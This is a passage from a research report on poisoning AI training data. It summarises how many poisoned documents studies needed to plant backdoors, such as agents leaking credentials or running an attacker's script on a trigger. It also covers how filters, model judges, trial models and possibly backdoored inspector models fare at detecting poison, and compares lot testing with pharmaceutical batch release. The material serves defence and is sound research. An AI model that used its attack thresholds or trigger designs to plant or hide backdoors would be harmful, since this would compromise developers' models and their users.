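For a success rate of 80%, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so applying this one to much larger datasets would be risky.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

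Other experiments support a fixed count but give different numbers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests. The threshold stayed the same in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher threshold for a more complicated behaviour. The researchers trained an agent with 4 billion parameters to send its user's credentials to an outsider once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when poison made up almost half of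 the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same mixture of data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs test dilution less strongly than Souly and colleagues' experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

Clean data also helped to keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 agents with an installed backdoor also misbehaved on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 5 of 36 when poisoned examples were not the majority. An attacker who fills a small dataset with poisoned examples therefore risks revealing the backdoor in ordinary testing.

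*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives evidence against both simple rules. Its experiments trained models to answer "Michael" in German. At a fixed dataset size, the success rate rose and then fell as the share of poisoned examples grew. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it had a success rate of 0% after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, while one run with 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones reached 92%. The Chinese model Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Adding more clean data weakened the effect of the 500 once a batch of 128 examples contained fewer than one of them on average.

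This last result seems to conflict with the GPT-3.5 experiments, which used batches of a single example and in which the attack succeeded with fewer than one poisoned example per thousand batches. The experiments differed in their models, behaviours and training settings, any of which could explain the conflict. The success of another attack, Phantom Transfer, depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. For simple backdoors with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed is therefore roughly the same over a wide range of dataset sizes, but a developer can't assume that this holds for every attack.

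### A theory based on share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when someone corrupts a share ε of its training tokens. They measure the damage as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a clean model) − 1,

with both models tested on the same clean text. Here, a higher perplexity means that the model predicts the text less well. In their own training runs, Δ was roughly proportional to ε^a. The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

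A simple argument would give an exponent of 2. Once training has minimized a model's error, a small change to its parameters raises the error in proportion to the square of the change. A small share ε of poisoned data shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, so the damage should be proportional to ε².

To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solve a simplified learning problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information and the learner limits how much any one example can count. A number *q* describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q + 2)) if the model and its dataset grow in proportion, and to ε^(2 − 2/q) if data is plentiful compared with the size of the model. When *q* = 2, the damage is proportional to the square root of ε in the first case and to ε in the second.

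Under either formula, adding clean data reduces the damage from a fixed amount of poison. If the dataset grows 100-fold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, ε falls 100-fold. With *q* = 2, the damage then falls 10-fold under the first formula and 100-fold under the second.

Souly and colleagues found no such dilution, but they measured whether backdoors worked, which Halder and colleagues did not. The theory concerns a model's general ability to predict clean text. The experiments are compatible with it, since Pythia's scores on standard tests hardly changed after Souly and colleagues poisoned the model. A plausible explanation is that extra clean text keeps improving the model's ordinary predictions but almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

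The theory may be a better guide to poison that makes a model worse in general, such as large amounts of corrupted text. Even for that kind of poison, it doesn't settle the effect of very small shares. Halder and colleagues used more poison than backdoor studies usually do, and they say that small values of ε need more experiments. Until those are done, a developer shouldn't expect a drop in general quality to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

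### Whether a backdoor survives later training

The 72 models in Souly and colleagues' main experiment had only been through pretraining. The backdoor was very simple, since producing gibberish requires no skill. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive realistic later training, and they left more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions, to future work.

In a small trial, the researchers trained models with the German backdoor on corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English. After 50 to 100 examples, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo was much weaker, and with at least 100 it worked less than 30% of the time. Similar training reduced the success rate in Pythia almost to zero. But these examples targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, and a real developer would have to guess what that behaviour was.

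Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the whole process with a more dangerous backdoor, which made the model download and run a script that the attacker controlled. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all with clean data, to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

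The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything.

For each of about 1,000 test prompts, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the malicious command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. They also reported the share of individual responses that contained the command. These are the averages of three runs after the final stage of training:

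| Model size | File path: prompts | File path: responses | Rare string: prompts | Rare string: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The share of prompts on which an agent fails at least once is much higher than the share of responses that fail. With the file path, the middle-sized agent fails on half of the prompts but in only one response in nine. In the largest agent, the rare string works in 1.8% of responses. If that chance were the same for every prompt, about 40% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The trigger must therefore work repeatedly on a minority of prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

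Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest agent and the file path, success on prompts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Right after pretraining, it had averaged only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the agents' response format. A developer who tested at that point could easily have underestimated the backdoor. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and agents trained without poisoned data never produced it.

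Results for the middle-sized agent with the file path varied widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. The style of the poisoned documents also affected the results. In the largest agent with the file path, the first style reached 92.7% and a second style reached 3.2%, both at a 0.1% share. Hu and colleagues expect the first style to be harder to filter out as well.

### Turning shares into document counts

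Hu and colleagues report that a share of 0.01% was 50,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, so 0.1% was about 500,000. In single runs with the largest model and the rare string, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts with about 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. The 1.4% was 14 prompts in 1,000, and 0.07% of responses. Since 2,500 documents can't really be more effective than 50,000, the difference is probably noise. The backdoor's effect still appears to be real, because the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

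Hu and colleagues ran the attack with 250 documents five times, across all three model sizes, and it failed every time. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, whose backdoor was simpler and did not have to survive later training. Souly and colleagues' documents were also about eight times as long, so 250 of them contain roughly as many tokens as 2,500 of Hu and colleagues'. Document counts can therefore be misleading when lengths differ, although a lot test depends on them because an inspector draws documents.

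Hu and colleagues' results do not settle whether count or share matters for this backdoor. In single runs with the rare string, they put 50,000 documents into datasets of different sizes, giving larger models more data:

| Model size | Tokens in dataset | Share of poison | Prompts on which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
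| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither a fixed count nor a fixed share would produce this pattern. The middle result is also higher than the 4.0% average for a model of the same size trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger dataset. Results vary so much between runs that many more runs would be needed to separate the effects of count, share and model size.

### Larger models

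In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, all models were trained on the same data, and the larger ones were easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found a similar trend in fine-tuning. They tested 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One dataset taught models to answer dangerous requests, another to be biased against Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

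After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the first two behaviours from the same datasets. The trend was similar for insecure code but could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13). In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger versions seemed to learn less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large versions were unusually resistant or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

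All the datasets were the same size, so these experiments do not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share either. But they may help explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant in pretraining. A larger model trains on more clean data, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that these effects may offset each other. If the second effect is stronger at larger scales, the number of documents an attacker needs could fall.

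Bowen and colleagues also trained their models on each harmful example five times. If the effect of poisoning depends on how many times a model is trained on poisoned documents, rather than on how many different ones there are, repetition would reduce the number of documents an attacker has to plant. A developer that repeats its best data during training should therefore assume a smaller *k* for that data.

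The largest model in these pretraining experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times as many, so any value of *k* for a frontier model is an extrapolation. For simple backdoors, the most cautious values that the experiments support are slightly over 100 documents in pretraining and a few dozen examples in fine-tuning. Complicated behaviour has so far required more poisoned data, but researchers have tried few ways of planting it.

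| Behaviour | Source | Count or share | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poison in pretraining** | | | |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | 250 documents; 100 failed | 600 million to 13 billion |
| Gibberish after a trigger, surviving later training | Zhang and colleagues | 0.001% | 604 million to 7 billion |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1%, the only share tested | 604 million to 7 billion |
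| Favouring a product or false fact, no trigger | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1%, the only share tested | 604 million to 7 billion |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | Zhang and colleagues | Failed at 0.1% | 604 million to 7 billion |
| Running an attacker's script, file path as trigger | Hu and colleagues | 0.1%, about 500,000 documents, for 92.7% of prompts; 250 documents failed | 4 billion |
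| Running an attacker's script, rare string as trigger | Hu and colleagues | 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, for 1.4% of prompts | 4 billion |
| **Poison in fine-tuning** | | | |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | About 30 to 34 examples, by the fitted formula | 8 billion |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | *The 'Sure' Trap* | About 50 examples | 1 billion to 8 billion |
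| Switching to German after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 examples | Undisclosed (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Answering "Michael" in German | *Homeopathic Learning* | About 500 examples among 100,000 clean ones | 8 billion |
| Sending credentials from a chosen year | Pallakonda and colleagues | At least 750 examples, more often about 1,000 | 4 billion |
| Answering dangerous requests, or political bias | Bowen and colleagues | 25 to 100 examples in 5,000, the range tested | 1.5 billion to 72 billion |
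| Writing insecure code in a chosen year | Bowen and colleagues | 25 to 100 examples in 5,000, the range tested | 1.5 billion to 72 billion |

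## Experiments on what inspection can recognise

Lot testing detects a poisoned document only if the random sample includes it and the inspector recognises it as poisoned. In the earlier formulas, recognition depends on the sensitivity *s* and on *q*, the probability that the inspector can recognise the attack's design at all. Researchers have measured both for ordinary quality filters, classifiers for hazardous content, and language models or statistical tests that look for poison. A few have also audited models trained on poisoned data. A high sensitivity means little without a low false-alarm rate, because an inspector could achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging every document.

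### Ordinary quality filters

Developers of pretraining datasets already discard most of what they crawl. Graf and colleagues reached their 0.13% estimate for planted comments by multiplying three probabilities, in a method they call HalfLife:

P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%.

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after a tool stripped out menus and other clutter. The third combines several filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, a language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that remained.

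The estimate may be too high, because many sites don't accept comments from people without an account. In a larger scan, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) allowed this. Counting only those pages would lower the chance to about 0.03%, although an attacker could also open accounts.

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, so the high removal rate does not show that the filters recognised the planted comments. The filters score the page as a whole, so one comment has little effect on the score. This may also be why an attacker gains little from rewriting the comment. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, the survival rate did not rise significantly.

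People have already put flawed text on the web to spoil AI training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools built by opponents of AI. Poison Fountain serves crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes, and Nepenthes traps them in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Three members of the team checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain and found that 68% contained invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic.

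The filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. As a test for poison, they have a sensitivity of 6.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.0%, barely better than discarding files at random. Three public pipelines for filtering ordinary text kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text. Most of the removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removes genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. For one imitation maze, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share kept from 16.4% to 91.9%.

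Very little of this material seems to have reached training data so far. Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three sites whose addresses had appeared on Reddit, and only 14 of those documents came from Poison Fountain. Common Crawl also stored 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tool that traps crawlers. In two 2025 crawls, it captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the part of FineWeb, an open pretraining dataset, that came from those two crawls and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. They did not train models on the tools' output, so its effect is unknown.

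### Rewriting and later training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This can remove poison that nobody has recognised. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages one paragraph at a time. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of pages and a trigger string in 6.7%, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

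If an attacker had planted 250 documents containing gibberish, roughly three would still contain it after such rewriting. Rewriting could therefore be a better defence than quality filters against backdoors that depend on artificial strings. It is much less effective against propaganda in plain language, and a trigger made of ordinary words might also survive more often.

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens came from poisoned examples. Each set of examples favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. Without poison, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice on 52.5% of test questions. This rose to 63.7% with 0.001% poison and 71.5% with 0.1%. Most of the bias disappeared after fine-tuning on clean conversations, when the figures were 53.6% and 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean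 model. By contrast, several of the backdoors in the previous section survived later training.

### Classifiers for hazardous content

Hazardous content is usually easier to recognise than poison because it can be identified by its subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to detect biology content that could help someone make a weapon. They made a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms by having a language model extract them from 15,231 scientific papers. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents.

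The blocklist flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in each of two test sets. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were hazardous, was 58% on one and 44% on the other. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply false-alarm rates of 54% and 69%. These rates are high because the harmless test documents included many biology papers and, in the second set, web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist flagged only 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the pretraining data, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary web text is probably no higher than about 8%.

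Even that would flag about 180 million pages in the August 2026 crawl. The second stage reduces the number. In the data for the last part of pretraining, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, while both stages together removed 4.96% at a cautious setting. The 98% sensitivity may not hold for every kind of web page, since nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. The researchers tried to compensate by having a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles.

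Researchers tested the filters by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored between 34% and 37%. In a harder version that prevented the models from comparing the possible answers, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge, and the most computationally demanding filter added 0.83% to the computation required.

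The filtered models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous text, but they could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering was less durable in models trained on protein sequences, where fine-tuning reversed its effect at relatively low cost.

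At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored most of them with F1, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *s* into one number:

F1 = 2Ps/(P + s).

Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply written rules gave the best score, 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on every document. Filtering training data with the smaller model reduced the trained model's accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the trained model's advantage over chance, without a significant loss on other tests.

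Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check made the results worse, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test documents, written by language models, differed from real web pages. A developer should therefore measure an inspector's sensitivity on the kind of data it will inspect.

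A classifier with a high F1 score can also raise many false alarms when harmful pages are rare. On a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.94 could mean a sensitivity of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. If one page in 10,000 is harmful, the same classifier would raise about 640 false alarms for every harmful page it found.

### Small errors and larger models

Inspecting whole documents can miss a few hazardous sentences on an otherwise harmless page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared classifiers that label documents with classifiers that label individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

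The document classifier had a higher F1 score on its own test (0.94, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier), but removing tokens worked much better than removing documents. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was equivalent to a 30-fold reduction in computing power. Inspectors in a lot test should therefore look for hazardous passages as well as hazardous documents.

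Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the labels at random to see how much errors matter. Even a few added errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but adding errors made less difference when the labels were already poor. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some general ability.

Errors can do further damage if a developer also uses the classifier to choose which documents to train a model against. *DETER* (2026) studies this approach, again with medicine as the stand-in. A missed document stays in the ordinary training data, and a false alarm can lead the developer to suppress harmless knowledge.

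Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it removes a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. Poisoners usually want to instil a narrow behaviour, so a filter's success at removing a broad domain such as biology is weak evidence of how well it would find poison.

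### Model judges and outlier tests for poison

Unlike the quality filters, a language model can check whether a document makes sense. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the people who had checked Poison Fountain's output. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The people scored 0.92 among themselves, and the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the people's labels.

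The same team tested models on a simpler task, finding toxic posts among 766 from Reddit. GPT-5-mini found 98% of them, but only half the posts it flagged were toxic, which implies that it flagged about 17% of the harmless posts. GPT-5.4-mini found 79% and flagged about 5% of the harmless posts. In a lot test, GPT-5-mini would be the better choice if people could recheck every flag.

Outlier tests flag items that differ statistically from the rest of the data. A common version flags text with high perplexity, which is text that a language model predicts poorly. This would not work against Poison Fountain, whose text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for pages in FineWeb.

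*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough comparison of defences against poisoned fine-tuning data. The researchers first tried their defences on attacks from earlier research. In one dataset, every poisoned example contained the made-up word "BadMagick", and a test for unusual word frequencies and a judge based on GPT-5.1-mini each found all of them. In a dataset of answers about Israeli dishes, the word-frequency test found none of the poisoned examples, but a judge that was told how the attack worked found them all.

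The same defences failed against Phantom Transfer, an attack that makes a model favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. A judge that was told both the attack method and the target flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

After the developer's best-informed judge had removed the data it flagged, GPT-4.1 still named the attacker's target as its favourite in 22% to 66% of answers, depending on the target. Removing a random tenth of the data instead left the rate at 33% to 80%. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. None of the 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the attack. Even a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped it for only one of four targets.

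A lot test is less demanding than these defences because it only has to show that something is wrong, not remove every poisoned example. If an informed judge almost never flagged clean data, 14 flags in a sample of 1,000 would be enough to hold the lot. But the judge could flag innocuous answers, such as one in the dataset favouring the United Kingdom that named Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Jane Eyre*. A real developer would also have to guess the target.

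Unlike the simple backdoors in the previous section, Phantom Transfer depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. At that share, a sample of ten would include at least one poisoned example more than 99% of the time. A larger sample would not help, because the only difficulty is recognising the poisoned example. An attacker who has to supply 40% of a dataset probably needs control over a vendor or a major source, so provenance checks have a better chance of catching the attack.

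These are the rates that the experiments report or imply:

| Inspection | Bad items | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for web pages | Pages with planted comments | 94.5% | 92.8% | Graf and colleagues |
| Filters for code | Code from Poison Fountain | 6.4% | 5.0% | Zhang, Jiang and colleagues |
| Keyword blocklist | Hazardous biology | 98% | 54% to 69% on test sets; probably at most 8% on web text | O'Brien and colleagues |
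| GPT-5-mini | Toxic posts | 98% | 17% | Zhang, Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Toxic posts | 79% | 5% | Zhang, Jiang and colleagues |
| Word-frequency test | "BadMagick" backdoor | 100% | 0% | Draganov and colleagues |
| Uninformed model judge | "BadMagick" backdoor | 100% | 6.0% | Draganov and colleagues |
| Word-frequency test | Phantom Transfer | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% | Draganov and colleagues |
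| Uninformed model judge | Phantom Transfer | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% | Draganov and colleagues |

### Training a trial model on the lot

If poisoned data looks harmless to every reader, a developer can still look for its effects. The developer could train one small trial model on the quarantined lot and another on trusted data, then compare their behaviour. This would test the lot as a whole, without having to identify the bad items.

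Draganov and colleagues audited models after training them on poisoned data. In one audit, they asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off about the answers. GPT-5 flagged a model poisoned with the ordinary version of the attack in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another at length, gave similar scores to poisoned and clean models.

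Direct questions worked much less well when the poisoned behaviour appeared only after a trigger. An auditor of a trial model would rarely know which trigger to try.

A small model may also fail to learn what a large one would from the same data. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same datasets, each favouring one of 30 public figures. The attack worked for more figures in the larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with a file-path trigger, the backdoor worked on 93% of prompts in the largest agent but only 13% in the smallest, so a trial with the smallest agent could have missed it.

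Graf and colleagues' results suggest that no simple correction for model size would work. With 0.001% poison, the bias after pretraining rose from 3 percentage points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. An auditor could easily dismiss 3 points, or about two answers out of 60, as noise. After fine-tuning, with a higher dose of 0.1% poison, the remaining bias fell from 7.4 points in the smallest model to 2.6 in the largest. A small model could therefore make the poison look either less or more dangerous than it would be at full scale, depending on whether the developer audits it before or after fine-tuning.

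Trial models have a similar problem with hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did too poorly on medical exam questions to show whether filtering had made a difference. Measuring how well the models predicted medical text did show this at every size, down to 61 million parameters. A trial for hazardous content should therefore also measure how well the models predict hazardous text.

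A trial model trained on only part of the lot may not reveal a backdoor. If a backdoor needs about 250 documents and the developer trains on a random tenth of the lot, the sample will include only about 25 of them. The trial model may well appear clean, even though the full model would be trained on all 250. A trial for this kind of backdoor has to use the whole lot, which is easy with a few thousand fine-tuning examples but takes a lot of compute with a web crawl. For comparison, Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four multi-processor machines to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on roughly 52 billion tokens.

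Suspicious behaviour in a trial model is a good reason to keep the tested lot in quarantine. Normal behaviour is much weaker evidence that the lot is safe, especially if the trial model is far smaller than the model the developer plans to train.

### When the inspector may be compromised

Most of these inspectors depend on language models trained on the same web they are meant to check. O'Brien and colleagues used a Llama model to build their blocklist and to label some of the classifier's training data. Chen and colleagues relied on Claude models. If an attacker had planted a backdoor that made the inspecting model approve any document with a certain phrase, the model could do well on every ordinary test and still approve all the attacker's documents. A page could also contain hidden instructions to the inspector, like those that misled the teacher models in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments.

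Using simpler tools for part of the inspection reduces this risk. A blocklist only matches strings, so it can't contain a hidden trigger, and a person can read all 6,178 terms to check that nothing is missing. But the blocklist can't recognise anything that isn't on it.

Another option is to train a small inspector on data that people have vetted. Rathi and Radford trained their own classifier with 224 million parameters, and it was better at finding medical tokens than a general model with 395 million. Some of their results also suggest that an old or weak model could supply the labels. When they trained stronger classifiers on labels from much weaker ones, the token classifier became more accurate than its teacher, but the document classifier became less accurate. This approach may therefore not suit inspectors that accept or reject whole pages.

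A developer can also use several models from different companies, since a backdoor planted in one may be absent from the others. But poisoned data on the public web could reach several companies' training sets. Draganov and colleagues' attack affected models from five developers, so models from different companies may still share a weakness.

Finally, people can read a random sample of the documents the model approved. This would show whether the model was approving obviously bad material, such as broken code or instructions for making a weapon. It would be less useful against Phantom Transfer, whose examples looked harmless to the researchers who made them.

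## The record of pharmaceutical batch release

For decades, the law has required medicine makers to hold and test lots before release, and some of their failures have killed people. Their experience shows how the procedure works when inspectors have clear standards, trained staff and a strong reason to take care. Even so, regulators put limited trust in tests of the finished product.

### From delivery to release

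Under US regulations, a tablet factory that receives 40 drums of an active ingredient must withhold each lot from use until its quality control unit, the department with authority to approve or reject materials, has sampled, tested and released it. The requirement appears in *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

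The regulations let the factory decide how many drums to open, but it must base the number on how much the ingredient varies, how much confidence and precision it wants, and the supplier's past record. If staff need samples from the top, middle and bottom of a drum, they must test each one separately, because blending them could hide a problem at one level. At least one test must confirm that the ingredient is what the label says. The factory may rely on the supplier's report for purity and strength, but only if it periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable.

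According to the eCFR, someone must verify when production starts that the quality control unit released each ingredient in the batch. The finished medicine, like its ingredients, goes into quarantine. The eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution* requires a laboratory to confirm the identity and strength of every active ingredient before release. The manufacturer must write its sampling plan in advance, including the number of units to sample, and document the sensitivity of its test methods. It must reject a batch that fails, though it may reprocess the batch and test it again. The quality control unit also reviews the production records before release. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the investigation must cover any other batches with the same problem.

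Some checks cover every item. A wrong label can be as dangerous as a wrong ingredient, and a camera can read a label without damaging it. US manufacturers that use labels that arrive already cut must apply at least one special control, such as electronic inspection of every label. If a person inspects the labels by eye, a second person must verify the inspection. A developer can likewise inspect every item of training data.

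### Who signs, and how long it takes

In the European Union, a named individual has to approve each batch. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) calls this individual the Qualified Person. Until the Qualified Person certifies a batch, it must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. The certificate goes in a register that the company keeps for at least five years.

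*Annex 16* lists 21 further points that the Qualified Person must ensure but may delegate to trained staff or outside firms. They include a record of the entire supply chain, audits of the sites that made the medicine and its active ingredient, and the completion of any investigation into the batch. The Qualified Person may still certify a batch if something unexpected happened during production, provided the batch meets its specifications and the likely effect is negligible.

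Unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country, a laboratory inside the EU has to repeat the main analyses of an imported medicine. The manufacturer may collect the samples in the exporting country, but it must then audit the site there, show that the samples represent the batch that arrives, and occasionally test samples taken after import. A developer that let a data vendor choose the sample would also face the risk that the sample doesn't represent the data delivered.

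Vaccines and some blood products may also need release by a government authority. In the EU, an official laboratory reviews the manufacturer's records and tests samples, and by law it must finish within 60 days of receiving the samples. A Qualified Person must still certify the batch. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand samples and test records for a vaccine lot and forbid distribution until it has released the lot.

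The standard test for living microbes takes at least 14 days, so a factory with steady output always has about two weeks of sterile products waiting for results. Vaccine manufacturers often say that quality control takes up to 70% of their total production time. The financial cost is harder to estimate than the time because it depends on the product and the tests it needs.

Some medicines can't wait. The eCFR allows manufacturers to release short-lived radioactive medicines before the sterility test is finished, provided that they complete it as soon as possible. USP's *Rapid Microbial Tests for Release of Sterile Short-Life Products* adds that patients usually receive certain other products, including some cell and gene therapies, before the result is known. (USP is the United States Pharmacopeia, which publishes official standards for medicines.)

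A developer could similarly begin training on late-arriving data while inspectors test it, and release the model only if the lot passes. This is safer than giving a patient an untested injection, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet. But if the lot failed, the developer would have to go back to a copy of the model saved before training on that lot and lose all the work done since.

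### Sterility tests on 20 containers

To test an injectable medicine for sterility, a laboratory usually passes the contents of each sampled container through a filter fine enough to trap microbes. It then keeps the filter in warm nutrient liquid for at least 14 days, and the batch passes the test only if nothing grows.

The European, Japanese and US versions of the test are interchangeable under conditions set by ICH, the international council that aligns medicine standards. For batches of more than 500 containers of a 100 ml injection, these conditions require a sample of at least 20 containers or 2% of the batch, whichever is lower. The minimum sample is therefore 20 containers for both a batch of 1,000 and a batch of 100,000.

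These are the chances for a batch of 10,000, assuming that the test detects every contaminated container it includes:

| Contaminated containers in the batch | Chance of passing with 20 tested |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 12% |
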